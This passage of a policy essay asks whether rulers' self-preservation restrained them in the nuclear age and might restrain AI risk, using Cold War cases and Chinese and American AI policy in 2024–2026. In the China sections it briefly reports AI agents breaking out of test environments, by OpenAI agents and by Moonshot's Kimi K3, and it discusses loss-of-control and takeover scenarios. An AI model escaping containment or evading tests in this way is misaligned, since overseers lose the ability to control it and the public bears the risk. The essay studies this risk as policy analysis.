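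Fidel Castro's conduct is harder to reconcile with the self-preservation argument. On the night of 26 October 1962, he wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack on Cuba within one to three days. If the Americans invaded to occupy the island, he wrote, the Soviet Union should never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and the invasion would be the moment to eliminate that danger for ever. Khrushchev took this as a request for a nuclear first strike. He answered that such a strike would have started a world war in which Cuba would have burned first. Castro replied on 31 October that Cubans had known they would be annihilated in such a war, and that he had meant the Soviet Union to act only after an invasion.

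Castro understood the danger and thought it would reach him. But he also expected the Americans to overthrow or kill him within days, so he had little left to protect. A ruler in that position may gamble for resurrection, as an earlier section explained, but Castro wasn't hoping to survive. Self-preservation can't restrain a ruler who is ready to die, and Castro seems to have preferred his enemy's destruction and a place in the history of socialism to a defeat he might have lived through.

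Castro was easier to persuade twenty years later. Danilevich says that in the early 1980s Castro pressed for a tougher Soviet line, up to possible nuclear strikes on the United States. His position changed considerably after the Soviet General Staff explained what such strikes would do to Cuba's environment. By then he had been in power for more than 20 years and faced no imminent invasion, so he had more to lose. In 1962, he had pictured Cuba's destruction as a heroic sacrifice in a war with the Americans, but now experts were telling him that his ally's bombs would poison the country. We have only Danilevich's word for this, and as a Soviet general he had reasons to present his colleagues as the sensible ones.

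### Threatening the rulers themselves

American officials were divided over what Soviet rulers feared most. At a White House meeting in April 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, agreed that it was the threat to the Soviet population. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, disagreed, according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012). Brown later argued in public that Soviet leaders placed a very high value on the survival of their regime and their means of controlling the country, and he thought the United States should threaten both.

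President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 on 25 July 1980. The text, in the State Department's *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, required planners to be able to direct most of the first American response at "military and control targets", which included command posts and communications. It also required separate attacks on the "political control system", which a president could order at once or hold back until later in a war. The directive doesn't explain what Soviet rulers were thought to value. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Carter War Plan Released* (2012) summarises the directive's purpose as deterring the Soviet Union by threatening its ability to fight a nuclear war and to "maintain its power".

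The theory makes sense if the ruler has a bunker. Suppose he thinks winning a war would raise the value of his prospects by 20%, and his bunker gives him a 90% chance of surviving it. The war is then worth 1.08 times his present prospects (0.9 × 1.2), so he fights, however many of his people die. If the enemy aims at the bunker and his chance of survival falls to 50%, the war is worth only 0.6 times his present prospects, and he stays at peace. PD-59 was in effect an attempt to make such bunkers unsafe, so that a ruler could protect himself only by protecting everyone.

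Both sides built shelters for their leaders. A 1978 CIA report estimated that the Soviet Union had enough blast shelters for practically all its leaders at every level, about 110,000 people, but for only 10% to 20% of its city residents. The United States had a secret bunker for Congress beneath a hotel in West Virginia, but never built shelters for most of its citizens. Leaders in both countries protected themselves much more than the public, as we would expect from the earlier table of AI dangers when a shelter might work.

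Rulers don't seem to have trusted the shelters enough to risk a war. Burr and Savranskaya write that nobody in the Soviet leadership believed the country could survive one, whatever official ideology claimed. But Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that until the early 1980s planners accepted that the country could survive, and even thought it could win by striking first. The politicians may have been more frightened than their generals, or Danilevich may have been describing what the plans assumed rather than what anyone believed.

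Nobody has shown that PD-59 made Soviet rulers more careful. American guidance had already included political and military leaders as targets in 1974. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that most of the equipment the strategy needed was still years away, and Ronald Reagan replaced the directive in October 1981. William Odom, the White House aide who did most to draft the directive, later wrote that the government did "little or nothing of consequence" to carry out the change in doctrine. Soviet leaders had also avoided nuclear war before the directive, so the fact that they avoided it afterwards doesn't show that the directive had any effect.

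Marshall Shulman, the State Department's chief adviser on the Soviet Union, warned that aiming nuclear weapons at Soviet leaders would make them feel more vulnerable and the balance between the two countries less stable. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be left to end the war if the United States destroyed the Soviet command centres. A ruler who expects the first missiles to kill him has a reason to avoid war, but during a crisis he also has a reason to fire before they arrive.

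### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet answer to this problem was Perimeter, known in the West as the "Dead Hand". It was meant to guarantee that the Soviet Union would retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Perimeter used command missiles which, once launched, would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the missiles still in their silos. Engineers began work on it in the mid-1970s, so PD-59 can't have been the original reason for it.

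Former officials disagree about how automatic the system was. According to Burr and Savranskaya's summary of the interviews, designers considered a trigger that would launch the command missiles without any human decision if sensors detected the light, seismic shock, radiation or air pressure of a nuclear attack. Danilevich said the leadership found this too dangerous and unreliable and stopped its development. Several others said the Soviet Union deployed the trigger but would have switched it on only in a crisis. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes a compromise that went into service in 1985. A few officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch if the leaders had activated the system, contact with them had failed, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions.

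Perimeter could make a ruler less likely to launch on an uncertain warning, because he knew that his country would retaliate even if he were killed. But the Soviet government kept it secret, so it did little to deter the Americans, and it made it possible for a war to happen after every ruler who wanted to stop it was dead. If Danilevich and Hoffman are right, Soviet leaders refused to let a machine make the final decision to launch, even though they feared being killed before they could make it themselves. This is some evidence that a ruler will limit a dangerous machine under his own command, though this limit was fairly easy to accept because human officers could do the same job almost as quickly.

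### Do personal dictators want the bomb more?

Nuclear weapons also protect rulers by deterring foreign invasion. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) argues that this protection appeals most to personalist dictators, who often have the most to fear from removal and have no strong party or officer corps to object to the cost and danger.

Earlier studies had mostly compared democracies with autocracies and found no consistent difference in how often they sought nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks divided the autocracies by how personal the ruler's power was, then tested whether this predicted which countries would start a weapons programme and when. After allowing for other influences, such as security threats, they found that personalist regimes were substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than other regimes. The result held when they used different programme dates and statistical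 models.

The main difficulty is that only about 20 countries have ever seriously tried to build the bomb, so the classification of a few countries matters a great deal. To take an invented example, suppose that 5 of 50 personalist regimes had tried, and 4 of 100 other regimes. The rates would be 10% and 4%. If a historian then decided that two of the five were not really personalist, the rates would be 3 in 48 and 6 in 102, both about 6%.

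It is also unclear whether personalist rule itself leads rulers to seek nuclear weapons. Serious foreign threats may lead a ruler both to concentrate power and to want a nuclear weapon. In *When Leaders Matter* (2015), Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz found that former rebels were more likely to pursue the bomb, and former rebels often become personalist rulers. Rulers who pursue a weapon may also fail to get one. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer shows that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had weakened their own states so badly that they couldn't manage their nuclear programmes properly.

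Personalist rulers can have rational reasons to keep a nuclear weapons programme. Gaddafi gave up Libya's in 2003, and rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him in 2011. North Korea's government publicly concluded that he should have kept it.

### Avoiding the attack but living with the accident

Rulers could avoid a deliberate nuclear war by not ordering an attack. They gave up little by holding back, because nuclear missiles were useful day to day only as a deterrent. But to reduce the risk of an accidental war, they would have had to keep fewer weapons ready to fire, and they feared that this would tempt the enemy to attack. By the mid-1980s, governments had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, and the two superpowers kept thousands of them ready to launch within minutes.

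An example with invented numbers shows why. Two rulers have each decided never to attack first, but neither can be sure the other has, so each believes he faces a 0.5% yearly chance of attack. Putting his missiles on alert would cut this to 0.1%, because the enemy could no longer expect to destroy them on the ground, but it would add a 0.3% yearly chance of an accidental war that kills both rulers. The table shows the total yearly risk as one ruler sees it.

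| | Rival not on alert | Rival on alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruler not on alert** | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| **Ruler on alert** | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Two rulers who care only about staying alive both go on alert, because each is safer on alert whatever the other does. This raises each ruler's risk from 0.5% to 0.7%, and at least six-sevenths of that 0.7% comes from accidents.

False alarms nearly led to accidental nuclear war. American computers mistakenly reported Soviet missile attacks in November 1979 and June 1980. During one of these alarms, Odom telephoned Brzezinski in the middle of the night to say missiles were on their way. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife, because he thought everyone would soon be dead. He was about to call Carter when Odom rang back to say it was a false alarm. Robert Gates, then an American intelligence official, tells this story in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996). Danilevich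 says that Soviet warning systems also gave "numerous" signals that officers could have taken for an attack.

These alarms increased the Carter administration's concern about its warning and command systems, according to the State Department. In June 1980, Carter signed a directive on keeping the government running after an attack. But a month later, the leaders of this democracy prepared to act faster on the kind of warning that had just proved false. PD-59 included plans for launching vulnerable missiles on warning that an attack had begun. White House staff had objected that this was "operationally a very dangerous thing", but Brown had insisted on it.

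Heuser (2016), in *Military Exercises and the Dangers of Misunderstandings*, writes that NATO's rehearsal of a nuclear release in November 1983 led to a Soviet nuclear alert. Danilevich remembers great tension that year, but he denies that the General Staff expected an attack and thinks the KGB exaggerated. If he is right, the danger was smaller than it looked, but a ruler who received the KGB's reports would not have known that.

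Governments took some precautions against accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to warn each other about accidental launches. The United States also put electronic locks on many of its weapons so that nobody could fire them without a code. These measures required little sacrifice, and the locks also strengthened leaders' control over their own forces. Rulers were much slower to take missiles off alert or give up large numbers of them, though these steps would have reduced the risk more.

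Losing control of AI would be more like an accidental nuclear launch than a deliberate attack. No ruler would order it, so he couldn't prevent it just by withholding an order. It could result from a series of decisions that each seemed to make him safer, such as connecting an AI system to the army or cutting a test short because a rival was ahead. It is also harder to avoid than an accidental launch, because a ruler benefits from a missile without firing it but benefits from AI by using it every day. He may also have no disaster like Hiroshima to show him the danger, whereas Khrushchev lost sleep over weapons that scientists had tested in front of witnesses, and Brezhnev trembled at estimates that his own generals believed.

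In two of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War, the decision rested with military officers rather than rulers. In October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba, harassed by American warships, reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a more senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Khrushchev's fear of war couldn't help there, because the submarine was out of contact with Moscow. In September 1983, Soviet satellite warnings indicated five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. With AI, the equivalent person might be an engineer on a night shift who sees a system behaving strangely. The ruler's wish to survive would help her only if he had already given her the authority to shut the system down.

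## What Chinese and American leaders have said and done about AI, 2024 to 2026

We know from General Danilevich that Brezhnev was afraid of nuclear war. Nobody has given a similar account of how Xi Jinping or Donald Trump feels about AI, so we have to infer their fears from what they say and do in public.

### Four motives for the same words

A ruler who announces that AI must always remain under human control may be afraid that AI will escape his control. He may be afraid of people who could use it against him, and mean only that his own government must control it. He may want a diplomatic advantage, such as the support of poorer countries or relief from a rival's export controls. Or he may be concerned for citizens who could lose jobs or savings to badly designed systems. The self-preservation argument works only if he has the first motive, but he gives up very little by making the announcement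 and could make it for any of these reasons.

An invented example shows how little we learn from a ruler's announcement. Suppose there is a 25% chance that his main motive is fear of losing control of AI, and the same chance that it is concern for the public, fear of human enemies, or desire for a diplomatic advantage. If he would make the announcement whatever his motive, hearing it should leave all four at 25%. Now suppose he stops his country's most advanced AI project. We might expect this from 40% of rulers who fear losing control of AI, 10% of those concerned for the public, and 5% of those with either of the other two motives. The chance that he mainly fears losing control then rises to 67%. If he lets the project continue, that chance falls only to 18%, because most rulers with this fear would also let it continue, perhaps expecting a rival to carry on.

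The table lists acts that would cost a ruler something. Each could still have an innocent explanation.

| Act | What it costs him | Other reasons he might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the computing power that his own developers use | Slower progress for his companies and army | A chip shortage, or a wish to help domestic chipmakers |
| Halting a project he has favoured | Money, and an admission that he was wrong | A quarrel with the company's owner |
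| Admitting foreign inspectors | Secrets that a rival could use | A concession in return for better trade terms |
| Passing a binding law on dangerous systems | The freedom to change his mind | A wish to control what AI tells citizens |

A limit tells us most if he applies it to his own army and security services as well as to private companies.

A ruler's concern for the public is harder to tell apart from fear for himself, because both give him reason to prevent a catastrophe. The best clue is whether he also protects citizens from dangers that can't affect him, such as losing a clerical job to AI.

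A ruler could also secretly limit a military laboratory, and we can't rule this out for either country. But a ruler who wanted the other side to stop too would have good reason to make his restraint visible.

### China's warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have written about the risk of losing control of AI since at least September 2024, when a standards committee under the country's internet regulator published an AI safety framework. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the committee could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control.

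An expanded version in September 2025 added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before doing these things. It also introduced a principle of preventing loss of control. According to an expert commentary later published on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

These passages closely match the danger in the self-preservation argument, and they appeared in a technical document for developers, where a government has little need to impress anyone. But the regulator published the framework in both English and Chinese and presented it as part of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme from 2023. The framework is also only advice, which developers are not legally required to follow.

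In February 2026, the state newspaper China Daily printed an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the headline *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (China Daily, 2026). His interviewer worked for People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Chinese leaders can therefore hear that superintelligence might be dangerous without relying on a chain of frightened officials, but they would still need those officials to tell them that a particular system was dangerous.

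The regulator and other agencies issued more specific guidelines in May 2026 for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from an agent's bad behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. That term covers much smaller failures than a takeover, but being able to interrupt a system would help with both.

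Xi himself called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (main passage translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*). He distinguished "endogenous" risks, which come from AI itself, from "derivative" ones, which come from its effects.

Xi's words carry more weight in China than a regulator's advice, because officials have to study them and show that they are acting on them. But in the same part of the speech he asked countries not to overstretch the idea of national security, according to Beijing Review's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Chinese officials usually describe American export controls as this kind of overstretch. His other three points were about open cooperation, respect for different civilisations,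 and a larger role for the United Nations, with help for poorer countries. The speech is consistent with a fear of losing control of AI, but also with mainly wanting better access to chips and more friends abroad.

A week later, the website of Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published a commentary on how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) wrote that something people had long worried about had finally happened. Zhong cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will escape control completely, and Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real.

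But Zhong Yan firmly rejected the idea of refusing to develop AI, and blamed the incident on America's market-driven approach and lack of attention to safety. Zhong also criticized the European Union's stricter rules for holding back innovation. American policy can't be the whole explanation, because in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

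### Chen Yixin and political security

On 13 September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a long article about AI in the internet regulator's magazine. He runs the country's main intelligence agency, so he is one of the people Xi would rely on to hear about threats. Zaobao's *中国国安部部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, a summary in a Singapore newspaper, lists his six risks in this order:

1. Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, threatening political security.
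2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier.
3. Chinese users leak secrets by putting sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. Other countries use their lead in AI to restrict China's access to technology.
5. AI could disrupt the way the state governs society.
6. AI is changing how armies fight.

Chen put political security first, which is the Chinese state's term for the safety of Communist Party rule. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke points out that he didn't mention human extinction. The dangers he described in most detail come from people, above all from foreigners. He named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as threats to China's infrastructure.

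Chen's remedies fit well with the earlier section's argument that fear of an enemy's AI pushes a ruler to build more of his own. He wanted closer monitoring and firm Party leadership, but also faster research on chips and software, and more data and computing infrastructure. He calls AI a new arena for rivalry among major powers and says that China must treat it as a strategic industry (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by Cowhig, 2026).

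Chen writes about spies and hostile propaganda partly because he is an intelligence chief, and his emphasis doesn't mean he denies that AI could escape control. But his concerns match the rules that China enforces. Since August 2023, binding regulations have forbidden companies to offer the public AI services that incite people to overthrow the socialist system. A technical standard of February 2024 calls for developers to test a model on at least 500 questions that it should refuse to answer, and to ensure it refuses at least 95% of them. The framework's passages on loss of control set no such pass mark for an AI that tries to copy itself or gain power.

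Chen's article appeared the same weekend that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Chinese state media rejected the proposal, though China is behind in the race and might be expected to welcome a slowdown by the leaders. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian retelling of a Newsweek article, reports that the nationalist newspaper Global Times saw a "hidden agenda" in the proposal because it would also keep advanced American hardware from China. If that is the objection, Beijing may oppose a slowdown that keeps China in second place but not one on equal terms. No one, including Beijing, has proposed a slowdown on equal terms.

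### The November article on human survival

China's prime minister, Li Qiang, told an internet conference in Wuzhen on 3 November that people must stay in charge of AI and that countries should prevent loss of control. He also urged them to support the large-scale use of new technology and to oppose a "digital iron curtain", according to *烏鎮峰會／李強提AI治理提倡議 反對構建「數位鐵幕」* (World Journal 世界新聞網, 2026).

Thirteen days later, Qiushi itself printed a much stronger warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human restraint. Qing Yuan added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that AI could threaten human survival.

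Observers disagree about how much this matters. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, an American researcher on Chinese AI policy, considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

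The commentary on the regulator's website had already mentioned human survival, but now the Party's main theory journal had done so too. Its editors seem comfortable with the passage, because the journal's website repeated it on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026). Malenkov had to retract his warning about nuclear war, but this passage should make it safer for a Chinese official to raise the danger of AI, because officials and engineers can now quote a Party journal.

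The article is weaker evidence of what Xi believes. Qing Yuan quotes Xi's July speech more than once, but the warning about survival isn't in the quotations. It is a single sentence that follows others on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and military AI. All these examples support the article's argument that no country can manage AI alone, so the world should cooperate through the United Nations and a new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

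The proposed remedies are also mild for a danger that could kill everyone. Qing Yuan suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, to build enough trust to move on to harder ones. Qing Yuan calls for red lines but doesn't say where they should be, wants to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and doesn't call for anyone to slow down.

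Starting with small projects such as sharing flood warnings may be worthwhile. According to the article, mistrust between the great powers has stalled cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Small successes could build some of the confidence each side needs to cooperate in an assurance game. But if the intelligence explosion came within a few years, this would be a very slow way to prepare for it.

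### What China paid for, and what it stopped

While officials were writing these warnings, the government was promoting AI in almost every sector. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and foreign cooperation. The plan's targets for adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents are more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In January 2025, state-backed investors set up a fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) for the AI industry. Cowhig reports that more than 500 million Chinese people had used AI applications by the middle of 2026.

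The part of the plan on government includes city management, public safety and law enforcement. The plan might never lead to a gradual loss of control, but a ruler who feared one would probably move more cautiously in these areas.

China has not announced any safety limit on the computing power its developers can use. In September 2025, its internet regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. This left them with less computing power, but the likely purpose was to make them buy Chinese chips. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported in July 2026 that regulators were considering restricting foreign access to China's best models. Such a rule would keep the models away from rivals and leave the Chinese state free to use them.

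Binding law has moved slowly too. A senior foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. Developers can commission outside safety assessments, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside its AI companies.

Xi has shown that he will accept large losses to control an industry. In November 2020, regulators stopped the $34 billion share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021, the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which wiped out most of a very large industry. He could therefore probably stop an AI project if he wanted to.

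There may soon be a good test of this. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". This is close to the intelligence explosion that Qiushi warned about. If Beijing ordered Zhipu to stop, or to prove first that it could control the result, that would be much stronger evidence than another speech. If the order applied only to private companies while an army laboratory did the same work, we should suspect that Beijing was more worried about who owned the AI than about losing control of it.

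Chinese developers may not share the alarm expressed in Qiushi. jacquesthibs has the impression that they expect AI to match human abilities but not go far beyond them. Xi would get much of his information about AI from such people. If they see AI as a very capable assistant, he may decide that ordinary supervision is enough.

### What Trump has said and done

Trump has the same personal stake as Xi but depends on a far larger coalition, so by the standard theory he should do more to protect the public.

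On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked an order that Joe Biden had issued in October 2023. It had required developers to tell the government about safety tests on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The next day, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced plans to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. That December, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

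In September 2026, as leading AI executives asked for caution, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported. Taken literally, this makes safety depend entirely on the president's judgment. It also assumes he will still be in charge when something goes wrong, which Aguirre doubts.

Xi visited Washington later that month. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments agreed on a way to communicate about AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November. But Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said.

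Trump's estimate of the lead could support the opposite conclusion. If the United States is a year ahead, it could spend three months on extra tests and still be nine months ahead. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a team with a large lead gives up some of it for safety. Trump's refusal to open American projects to China makes mutual inspection unlikely, even though inspection could show Beijing that an American pause was real.

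On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an agreement on AI safety at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, outside auditors and a committee on each company's board. These measures are useful, and the auditors might find faults that a company would rather hide. But Trump gave up almost nothing by signing it. The agreement is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could abandon it when it became inconvenient.

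The strictest American limits on computing power apply to China, but the government has alternately tightened and loosened them. In December 2025, Trump announced that he would approve licences to sell Nvidia's advanced H200 chips there. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the decision by arguing that superintelligence was not close. By September 2026, Trump was calling AI as a whole "super intelligence".

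On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, his administration tightened its chip export controls again. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could otherwise use them in data centres. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. In an interview that week, Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced.

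Chip controls could make a catastrophe less likely by slowing China's AI development. But they don't show that Trump fears losing control of American AI, which they don't slow, and a wish to stay ahead would explain them at least as well. The changes of direction also suggest that he hasn't been acting on a settled view of the danger. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that divisions within his administration drove the latest controls.

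On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing any international rules that would "control and stifle" AI. The next day, according to jacquesthibs, he told reporters that he and Xi agreed "that we're going to do some joint guardrails". The source's title also quotes him as saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super."

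This was a change of tone from a president who had dismissed guardrails two months earlier. The two November statements can be consistent, because a deal between two countries isn't a global regulator. A leader in an assurance game would want his rival to accept the same limits, so "joint" is a good sign. But he didn't say what the guardrails would be, and any of the four motives could explain a promise to write some. The motive will be easier to judge if either government publishes limits that apply to its own most advanced projects.

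### An agreement that nobody wrote down

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported the most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting. He told the television channel CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The American broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement.

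The Chinese accounts are vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The official Chinese summary of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Neither account confirms that Xi accepted a rule about military decisions.

The two countries have put a similar promise in writing before. When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments recorded their agreement that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise covered much less than Bessent's version would and provided no way to check whether either side kept it, but each government could at least cite the other's written words.

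Even a written version of the Shenzhen agreement would leave difficult questions about human approval. Suppose an AI system proposes 400 targets during an eight-hour shift and one officer has to approve them all. He would have 72 seconds for each and would probably agree with whatever the system recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that commanders could come to depend on such recommendations under the pressure of war. He also said China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. An army that wants this speed has a strong reason to make human approval as quick as possible.

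Rulers have a personal reason to keep humans in military decisions, whatever they think about extinction. A machine that could start a war alone would take away their most important power, and a general or a hacker might take control of it. Soviet leaders seem to have refused to let Perimeter launch missiles without human officers for similar reasons. The agreement would be one of the easier precautions for Xi and Trump to keep, because it protects their authority as well as their lives. It would be harder to keep if a war were going badly and they thought a faster, fully automatic system could save them.

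### Two leaders can't test the theory

Xi and Trump have behaved more alike than selectorate theory would predict. Each says that AI needs watching, promotes it heavily and tries to deny the other an advantage. Neither has publicly halted one of his country's leading projects for fear of losing control of it. But two leaders are far too few to show that the size of a ruler's coalition makes no difference to how he treats AI.

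Other differences between Xi and Trump could hide the effect of coalition size. Suppose each would otherwise spend $10 billion on precautions, but a small coalition cuts this by $6 billion, and so does being ahead in the AI race, because whoever is ahead has more to lose by stopping. Xi, with a small coalition, and Trump, with a lead, would each spend $4 billion. Comparing them would show no effect of coalition size, even though it had cut Xi's spending by more than half.

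Trump has two years left in office, while Xi has had no term limit as president since 2018. American companies build the most advanced AI with private money and can criticise the government openly. Chinese companies are also mostly private, but the Party can discipline them without going through an independent court. The two leaders also hear different arguments, because no Chinese legislator could campaign against Xi's AI policy as American legislators can against Trump's. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay doubting that humans could keep control of a vastly superior intelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, used it to argue for pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence.

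Trump is also less tied to his voters than most leaders are. He can't run again, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that his party lost ground in the midterm elections. As an earlier section explained, this should make him more willing to spend on his own survival, but he hasn't noticeably done so. He may not believe the danger is serious, he may think he can control AI, or he may value American dominance enough to accept the risk.

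We don't know where China belongs on the scale. The Party's Central Committee, which formally chooses the top leaders, has about 200 full members, and the Politburo it elects has 24. Xi's coalition is over a hundred people if he needs most of the Central Committee, but it may be a few dozen if he needs only the army's commanders and a few senior colleagues. Some scholars would make it much larger, because the Party has to deliver jobs and order to keep the loyalty of its roughly 100 million members. As the first section explained, Gallagher and Hanson doubt that the idea of a winning coalition applies properly to such regimes.

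Xi's treatment of his colleagues makes it harder to estimate how much money and attention he can spare for AI. In October 2025, the Party expelled He Weidong, one of the two generals directly below Xi in the military command. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Xi could remove him safely because he never needed him, or removed him because he needed the army and no longer trusted the general.

The change from Biden to Trump is a cleaner comparison in one respect, because the American constitution and the number of voters a president needs stayed the same. Biden required developers to report their safety tests, and Trump cancelled the requirement within hours of taking office. Coalition size can't explain that difference, which probably came from what each president believed about AI and which companies and supporters he listened to.
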